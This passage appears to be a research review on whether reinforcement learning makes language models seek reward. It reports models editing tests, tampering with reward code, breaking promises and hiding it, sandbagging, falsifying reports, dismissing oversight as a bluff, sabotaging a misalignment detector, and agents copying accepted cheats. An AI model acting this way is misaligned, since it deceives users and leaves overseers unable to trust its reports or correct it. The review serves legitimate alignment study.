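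Averaged over all 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities trended upward from the early to the late checkpoints. The estimated probability that the gap had grown was 1.000 for all three. The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

Greater obedience to any authority described in the documents doesn't explain the rise, because the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should then have changed as well. Better recall of the documents could still fit the results. If the early checkpoint already favored the grader slightly and had no preference among the others, better recall would strengthen the preference for the grader without creating new ones. Højmark and colleagues tested this sort of explanation, including better learning from the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted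 for the rise.

The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involves a promise, but weaker on the moral dilemmas and on a set of more realistic programming exercises, where some gaps were uncertain or shrank slightly. The team does not know why. The latter two may draw out less reward-seeking, or the models may have remembered the documents less often while doing them.

### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

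Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences.

The test was a programming task that the model could finish only with a particular file-editing tool. But to get the necessary permissions, it first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

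| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, and nearly all of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This would make sense if the model had already learned to assume, after a long run of outcome-based training, that graders reward finished tasks. The late checkpoint could also be made to look very honest. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that its developers wanted the opposite.

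In one transcript, which the team picked for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if it kept its word. It concluded that it should make the promise and use the tool anyway, and it didn't tell the user.

The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on its behavior at the early checkpoint but a large effect at the late one.

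These results come closer than any others to showing that outcome-based training produces a motive, because a narrow habit cannot explain them. A model with a fixed routine of finishing the task by any means would have broken its promise equally often under both beliefs. Opportunism could well explain why the model changed its behaviour after reading the documents, but it explains the direction of the change less well. A model that was only trying to work out what people wanted from it would have had more reason to follow the leadership than the grader.

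A more innocent explanation is that the model may think it is doing what its developers want. According to a comment on *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, o3's checkpoint often convinced itself that the developers really wanted a misaligned action. A model might read that the leadership demands honesty, disbelieve it, and treat the grader's preference as better evidence of what the company wants. The transcript with the promise doesn't seem to fit this explanation, since the model called its own plan a deception, but it is a single transcript.

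### Checks on models with known motives

Nobody knows what o3's checkpoints optimise for, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known trait. They trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. For each, they told the model to act for that authority, kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own aim, and trained it on the results.

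On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The team attributes this to the training rather than the measurement, because this version had learned its role least well and the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing the result.

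These organisms had learned from examples to please someone. A harder test used two models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. The table shows the gap for comprehensions on the short Python problems before and after that training.

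| Model | Average over users, leadership and EU law | Users only |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 to 86 points | 29 to 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 to 15 points | 0 to 7 points |

The difference between the models matches what Redwood saw during training, when gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly. The documents also described OpenAI's leadership and graders, which may be less relevant to Kimi.

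If training had taught gpt-oss-120b only to edit test files, an unrelated style choice, whether to use list comprehensions, should not have become so much more sensitive to the grader's preferences. So for this model at least, learning to hack went along with a broader tendency to give the grader what it rewards. The experiment does not establish that the hacking caused this change, because Højmark and colleagues compared the models that learned to hack only with the unmodified models, not with a third copy trained for as long on tests it could not edit. Reinforcement learning on sound tests might have produced part of the increase, since the gap also grew during the o3 run, in which successful hacks were rare.

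### How the measurement could mislead

The tests use finetuned copies, but the conclusions are about the original models. If the documents used for finetuning changed more than the intended belief, those other changes could explain the gap. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which discuss Claude's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, can raise or lower how often it hacks. Højmark and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving AI behaviour out of their documents and by matching the length and number of documents for each authority, but they did not broadly compare the original and finetuned models on unrelated prompts.

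Documents about one authority might also be more convincing than documents about another. That could distort the size of a gap at any one checkpoint, but not its growth across checkpoints, because every checkpoint was given the same documents.

A bigger problem is that the models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task, although they could state them when asked directly. This happened even after the team changed the usual recipe to make the beliefs more prominent. Poor recall pushes the gap toward zero, so a small gap is weak evidence that a model does not seek reward. The team needed many rounds of adjustment before the method worked reliably.

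Random variation between training runs looks manageable. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rate of comprehensions ranged only from 82% to 86%. However, this range probably understates the variation because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

The most important limitation is that the rising trend comes from a single production run. The tasks were also mostly short and simple. The measure is relative, so it shows only that the grader influenced the model more than users or leadership did. Something the team did not test, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models, might have influenced it even more.

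In the comments on Højmark and colleagues' post, one of the team said that fake documents might fail on future models with a more coherent picture of the world, because they could notice that the claims were false.

### An attempt to repeat the result on OLMo-3

Outsiders cannot examine o3's checkpoints, but they can examine OLMo-3's, because the research institute Ai2 released the model in November 2025 with the data and checkpoints from every stage of training (*Olmo 3*). *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026), a project for the AI safety training course ARENA, reported trying the method on OLMo-3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and not finding the effect.

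The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning did not make OLMo-3 a reward-seeker. If so, outcome-based training does not always make a model seek reward, and we still need to explain what was different about o3.

The amount of training is one possible explanation, since OLMo-3 is a much smaller project than o3. Other work on the OLMo family hints that the amount matters. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes a comparison between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1, which differ only in that OLMo-3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. Helff and colleagues also first saw shortcuts on their train puzzles after this extra training. Noticing a test is different from trying to please its grader, but a model has to notice the test first.

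The kind of task may also explain the null result. OLMo-3 did train against unit tests, according to an Ai2 researcher's account, *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, so a lack of automatic graders cannot be the reason. But a model that only writes one program and is then scored has little chance to investigate how the scoring works. Checkpoints of o3 often searched their surroundings for a grading script and read it, which suggests they had worked in environments where this was possible.

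OLMo-3 and the o3 checkpoints may also have differed before reinforcement learning began. OLMo-3 might have inherited some attention to graders from QwQ-32B and R1, whose reasoning it had imitated, leaving less for its own reinforcement learning to add. Its remarks about being tested partly support this, since they became much more common during supervised finetuning. But they dropped sharply during the training on preferred and rejected answers, then rose again during reinforcement learning. That middle stage might equally have made OLMo-3 less inclined to seek reward. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training that could have done the same.

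Finally, the method may have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents and training settings were not good enough. They adjusted their own setup for a long time before it worked, whereas vigji was working within a course. The team also retrained all of o3's parameters, while vigji published adapters, small add-ons to a model that otherwise stays fixed. This difference probably doesn't matter, because the team found large gaps when it used adapters on gpt-oss-120b.

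The weight the null result deserves depends on that last possibility. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a null result lowers the probability of a drive in OLMo-3 from 50% to 27%. If a first attempt at the method would detect the effect only half as often, whether or not the model has a drive, the probability falls only to 42%. Either way, the result is weak evidence about o3, whose large gaps still need an explanation. But it weakens the claim that any model trained on verifiable rewards will come to seek them.

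### What o3 wrote about its graders

An OpenAI post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) provides separate evidence from the reasoning that o3 wrote during the same training run. They tracked what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model is metagaming when it reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, or whether anyone will check its survey answers.

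Metagaming rose during the run in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. One narrow form of it, explicitly remarking that a scenario looked like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. The model had not trained on alignment tests. It also began to use odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing it. In one scenario, metagaming increased steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise.

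Schoen and Nitishinskaya also mention that the rate of successful reward hacking they observed in the training environments stayed very low over this period. If their monitoring was reliable, the model's attention to the grader grew even though few hacks earned reward. This fits the argument that working out what a grader checks also helps a model earn reward on tasks without faults. The growth is hard to explain by a minority of faulty tasks alone, which suggests that repairing those tasks would not have stopped it.

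Thinking more about graders did not always change the model's actions. In one scenario, the model can give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

Researchers also disagree about what the transcripts show. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* reexamines some of them and expresses doubt that they contain troubling metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves describe metagaming as harmless in itself and broadly useful. They also admit that the late checkpoint's reasoning was often so tangled that they could not tell whether the model believed it was in training or in a test.

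*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* sets up other conflicts between the prompt and a hint about what will score, similar to the request for an odd number that the late checkpoint ignored. Across different wordings of the instructions, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when explicitly told that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it decided that the threat of review was a bluff. When the researchers wrote the hint in an obscure, hard-to-read programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

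Readers of that experiment disagreed about which kind of reward-seeker would behave so openly. One argued that a model with a long-term plan would have avoided giving itself away. Someone replied that the checkpoint had been trained only for capabilities, so it had no reason to think that open disobedience would have bad consequences for it.

Safety training then changed the picture unevenly. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3.

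| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying regulatory logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given |
| Answering badly on purpose to avoid being withheld from release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The first row could mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons or that it learned to stop writing down its calculations, and the figures don't show which. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the researchers behind the contrastive method, begins with the question of whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align.

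Written reasoning is an incomplete record. On Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, both o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model acted on the grader without mentioning it. The early and late checkpoints barely differed on either count, so a developer who relied on reading these transcripts would have missed the large difference that the contrastive method found between them.

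### Representations of the grader inside Claude

Using a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that the model was attending to graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also used simple classifiers to show that Claude Fable 5 internally represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that the difference grew during training.

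A reader's comment on Højmark and colleagues' post quotes the Fable 5 system card. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text, and checked its results with the classifiers. Unspoken awareness of the grader was most common in programming environments where the grader was easy to exploit. It usually seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the evidence suggested that the model was deliberately trying to satisfy the grader. Another technique, which tries to break activity into separate features, failed to find grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that the concept is too complex for this technique to capture.

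Anthropic then used a technique called steering to test whether this awareness affects behaviour. It found three directions in the model's activity that corresponded to awareness of a grader, and pushed the activity the opposite way while the model worked. Three behaviours that Anthropic believed its graders encouraged became less common, and the model earned less reward in the same environments.

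This seems to mean that part of the model's measured performance in training depended on tracking the grader. Whether it supports a joint cause depends on which part. According to the system card, the behaviours that declined were mostly superficial habits of style and presentation, some of which were not obviously desirable. Suppose a program earns up to 10 points for working and up to 2 for tidy presentation. If steering lowers the average score from 9 to 8, the model may be solving just as many problems but presenting its solutions less tidily. The quoted results fit that explanation and contain no evidence that the steered model became worse at programming.

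Anthropic's steering results do not rule out the possibility that attention to the grader contributed to the gains in skill either. Anthropic steered a model that had already learned its skills. Attention to the grader might have helped the model learn them, then become unnecessary once careful programming was routine, and steering afterwards would not reveal this. A direct test would suppress the grader representation throughout training, then compare the resulting model with a normally trained copy on problems neither had seen, using a check that gives no credit for presentation. If the suppressed copy learned more slowly, that would suggest that attention to the grader had contributed to the gains.

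Grader awareness is also only part of the explanation for Fable 5's habits. When Anthropic made its training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same programming behaviours changed considerably, while grader awareness fell modestly, if at all. Suppressing the awareness did not make the model markedly more misaligned, as it might have if the model had been behaving well only to satisfy the grader.

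Benchmarks have graders too, so they raise the same problem as training rewards. Some of o3's growing attention to how engineering tasks are graded may have made its work more careful, but some, such as guessing how tests are written, may help only on benchmarks. Both raise the score, so a rising score cannot show how much of a model's improvement would remain on users' ungraded work.

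## Does hacking spread to tasks where it was never rewarded?

How far hacking spreads should depend on what the model learned. If it learned a narrow habit, such as labelling difficult tests "skip", it should hack only on similar tasks. If it learned to pursue reward, it should also hack on any other task where it can work out how to win the grader's approval. Cheating many times in training might also lead the model to see itself as the kind of AI that cheats, and it might then lie or sabotage work even when nobody is scoring it. Researchers can test these possibilities by training a model to hack on some tasks and observing it on others.

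| What training produced | Similar coding task | Unfamiliar grader, new exploit | Harmful act that earns no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow habit | hacks | does not hack | declines |
| Drive for reward | hacks | hacks | has no reason to act |
| Changed self-image | hacks | probably hacks | may go along |

Real tests rarely fit the last column perfectly, because a model may suspect that any scenario is graded.

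### From flattery to tampering

In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and later ones rewarded acts like altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own training code for the first time. It rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful never tried this in 100,000 trials.

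A narrow habit of flattery would not lead a model to edit code. But the model tampered in only 0.14% of trials, far less often than we would expect from a model with a strong drive for reward. The researchers had also told it that it was in training. Training away the flattery greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, so the two behaviours were at least partly linked.

Nishimura-Gasparian and others also found in 2024 that models trained to exploit some environments then exploited new ones, as Hu and colleagues note. A later experiment tested whether minor cheating leads to serious cheating. Researchers generated about 9,000 imaginary tasks. The prompts explained how the reward was calculated and made clear that the exploit was forbidden. In one task, an AI flies a drone through a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for each hot spot it records. It can raise its score by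 starting a fire with a welding torch and deleting the evidence from its log.

After the researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 to hack on tasks where hacking did only minor harm, its hacking rate on tasks where hacking required serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Finetuning it to hack on tasks without oversight also raised its hacking rate on tasks where it had to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%. However, the tasks all had the same structure, so the model may have learned to exploit scoring rules only when a prompt spells them out.

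In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues finetuned models on a more varied set of toy conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant exploits its grader. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then hacked on unseen tasks, including more realistic ones and ones with worse hacks. Some, but not all, of the models also became misaligned in other ways.

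These models were finetuned to imitate an assistant that was visibly cheating, so they may have learned to play that character. Training on a reward score alone might not have the same effect.

### Exploits learned from reward

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues took models that had learned to hack number puzzles and gave them ordinary programming problems from two public benchmarks, and the models cheated there too. Of two models examined closely, one had hacked the puzzles almost entirely by overwriting the test, and the other by changing the target number to one it could reach. On the programming problems, the researchers instead counted cases where models copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer. The cheating had therefore spread beyond the original exploit, but only to other programming tasks with visible tests.

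*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compares four more varied exploits. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains them:

- behaving safely only when a prompt is written in the style of a test
- claiming that its own answers are correct when audits are rare
- writing poor summaries that share many words with a reference text
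- editing a score field instead of solving the problem

Models often discovered these exploits through reinforcement learning, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. The exploits transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". IBM's article calls them general skills, a stronger claim than the paper's abstract makes.

Other models picked up the exploits by imitating a model that had learned them. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were more persistent than those learned by imitation. This is a reason to worry about reinforcement learning in particular, but it is not evidence of a motive, because a narrow habit can also be hard to remove.

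Yudelson and Ivanov tried to make hacking spread as widely as possible. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of programming tasks, designed so that no single exploit would solve them all, and did not tell the models about any exploits. The models found many on their own. For example, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

Both models then hacked more often in unfamiliar environments, including Palisade's chess test. In one new task, a model could speed up its work by using more processors than allowed, but it found a different exploit and did long calculations before the timer started.

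But the models often tried one exploit and gave up. In a maze task, they could have searched the folders for the file that calculated the reward. They usually didn't look, though the few times they found it, they exploited it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training taught the models a set of hacks and a slight preference for using them, because a general drive to hack would have raised hacking more evenly.

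This is a reasonable reading, but a model with a drive to hack could also hack unevenly if it is bad at searching for hacks. The researchers slightly penalised long responses during training, which may have discouraged exploration. They also concede that longer or better-tuned training might have made the models more consistent.

### When other misbehaviour follows

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, recall that models finetuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

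In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same effect. They gave a pretrained model information about exploits, then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's production training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a deliberately weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Later training on human preferences made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in programming work.

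A changed self-image predicts this sort of sabotage, whereas a narrow coding habit or a drive for reward doesn't obviously predict it. But the model's prior knowledge of the exploits makes it harder to tell what caused the change.

MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied that knowledge either in the prompt or through synthetic documents about reward hacking. Without it, Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find the hacks at all. The documents could also have taught the model to associate hacking with being a bad AI. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that their documents did not raise misalignment before reinforcement learning began. But for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models. The documents alone made two of them more misaligned.

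The AISI team found that the models learned to hack in most settings, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs that used documents and ended in hacking, the average misalignment score was only 6–13%. Much of that came from a scenario in which the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for breaking the law. One model did so 65% of the time. In the scenario, the firm will expand the AI's role if another human trader is caught, so a model that had learned to succeed by any means might frame the colleague without having become generally malicious.

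*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer increase in misalignment in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The increase appeared only in runs where the model learned to hack. Other experiments found almost no increase.

| Experiment | How the model learned about the exploits | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | prompts or documents | sabotage, deception, help for bad actors |
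| Golechha and colleagues | prompts or documents | some, mostly in two scenarios |
| Jose and Stastny | prompts | clear increase |
| OpenAI's o3-mini model | reinforcement learning | 0% on the main test |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | reinforcement learning | close to zero |

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the o3-mini result, using a model that Baker and colleagues had trained. It reports that a hacking version of GPT-4o also scored 0%, although an internal feature associated with a toxic character became more active. A behavioural test could therefore miss a small change in how a model represents itself.

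In the table, wider misbehaviour appears mainly where researchers had described the exploits in advance. The descriptions may have made the model see its later behaviour as cheating. But the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and training settings, so the pattern is only suggestive. The choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Yudelson and Ivanov made both of their models broadly misaligned with supervised finetuning.

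### Giving permission to hack

If wider misbehaviour depends on what a model takes hacking to mean, changing that meaning should reduce the misbehaviour even when the reward stays the same. Inoculation prompting is meant to do this by requesting or permitting the hack only in the training prompt.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in supervised finetuning. They trained a small model on solutions that hard-coded the expected output for one visible test, with prompts that told it to write code that works only on that test. When tested without this instruction, the model hacked less and solved more problems properly than a copy trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

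The hacking itself continues during reinforcement learning because it still earns reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that giving a model permission to hack greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking increased it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic now uses inoculation prompts when it trains Claude.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit. One of their prompts told the model that hacking was "considered aligned behavior in this case". The model ended up hacking in nearly every attempt, but on other tests it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

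The reward alone cannot explain the wider misbehaviour, because hacks earned the same reward with and without permission. One possible explanation is that training changes a model only as much as is needed to earn the reward. An obedient model can use a permitted hack and remain obedient. If the prompt forbids the hack, the model has to become less obedient to earn the reward, and this may affect its behaviour on other tasks.

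Permission to hack does not change which actions score, so a drive for reward should form about as easily with it as without it. Such a drive is therefore a poor explanation for the wider misbehaviour, and inoculation might prevent sabotage and deception while leaving the drive intact. Yudelson and Ivanov's models sought reward more often after training but were not broadly misaligned, and similarly trained models became more sensitive to what they believed the grader rewarded. Good behaviour on misalignment tests is thus weak evidence that a model lacks a drive for reward.

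Some results don't support the idea that meaning matters. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation, and in two of their scenarios the models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, telling a model midway through training that hacking was profoundly unsafe and unacceptable. The model briefly hacked less and then resumed, but its other misbehaviour did not increase. Its reasoning never mentioned the warning, so it may have learned to ignore it rather than defy it.

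Inoculation may also hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if its meaning was the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when models learned from their own outputs or from examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning. Developers therefore need to test inoculated models with prompts like the ones used in training.

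### Documents that describe hacking

Hu and colleagues used documents that described hacking without demonstrating it. One set presented Claude as an AI that often hacks, and the other presented it as an AI that never does. In their largest model, the hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. The first set also raised the share of responses containing reasoning about maximising reward, from 0.5% to 7.3%.

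No action had earned a reward here, so the change did not come from a reinforced habit. The models may instead have learned how an AI like them is supposed to behave. Realistic later training removed most of the worst effects, including almost all attempts to overwrite tests. In a further experiment, reward-seeking had become very rare after finetuning, and the models were then trained in an environment that encouraged hacking. Afterwards, those that had read the documents about a hacking Claude sought reward substantially more often.

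Jose and Stastny tried replacing an inoculation prompt with training documents. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model trained on them described hacking favorably, even when challenged, and approved of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment score was higher than that of models not trained on the documents (0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36).

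A model's stated opinion of hacking therefore poorly predicts what it will learn from being rewarded for it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment. When they instead invented an association between hacking and judging acts by their consequences, the model reasoned that way more often after learning to hack. Documents may be better at creating associations than at breaking them, at least at this scale.

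### Agents that copy a teammate

Hacking can also spread between models without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave released models problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code.

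Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Seeing an accepted cheat also influenced other OpenAI models and two open models. It did not influence Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although peralice found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on a different benchmark.

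A drive for reward could explain the copying if agents treated "accepted" as information about the grader. In one experiment, Vaid gave lone agents no cheat to copy but told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. The lone agents' cheating cannot be imitation, but the added sentence may have changed how they read the rules, by implying that passing the tests mattered more than the ban on special-casing.

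Approval was not the only influence. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents still cheated, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated. An agent influenced only by approval should have been more cautious, although it could run the visible tests and see that the cheat passed.

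Imitation explains these cases better, because agents saw a working method in the record. Seeing a working cheat, even with no name or label attached, raised cheating among lone agents from 4 to 12 out of 60. But imitation does not explain why agents copied identical code less when its acceptance was reversed.

The agents often cited the acceptance as their justification, which suggests that it changed how they read the rules. Vaid also used a probe to look inside a small Llama model for the idea that cheating is permitted. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak support. Mistaken beliefs about the test don't fully explain the cheating, because agents who were told that the test was faulty still often cheated. A note disclosing the fault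 cut cheating by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, but by Luna only from 95% to 81%.

A case at Google DeepMind looks more like a response to incentives. According to Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working on 71 open problems when one found an exploit in the scoring system. The exploit spread through a shared library and direct messages. Some initially reluctant agents adopted it under competitive pressure, while others challenged the cheating.

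A changed reading of the rules and a ready-made method explain Vaid's results better than a lasting motive to cheat does. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the effect depended mostly on what was in the conversation.

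An experimenter could test for a motive by having the automatic system accept a cheat that the project's leader condemns. An agent driven by reward should follow the system, and one trying to understand the rules should follow the leader. The effect could also last if developers trained later models on a team's accepted work, since a few hacks among the examples were enough for hacking to start spreading in *Countdown-Code*.
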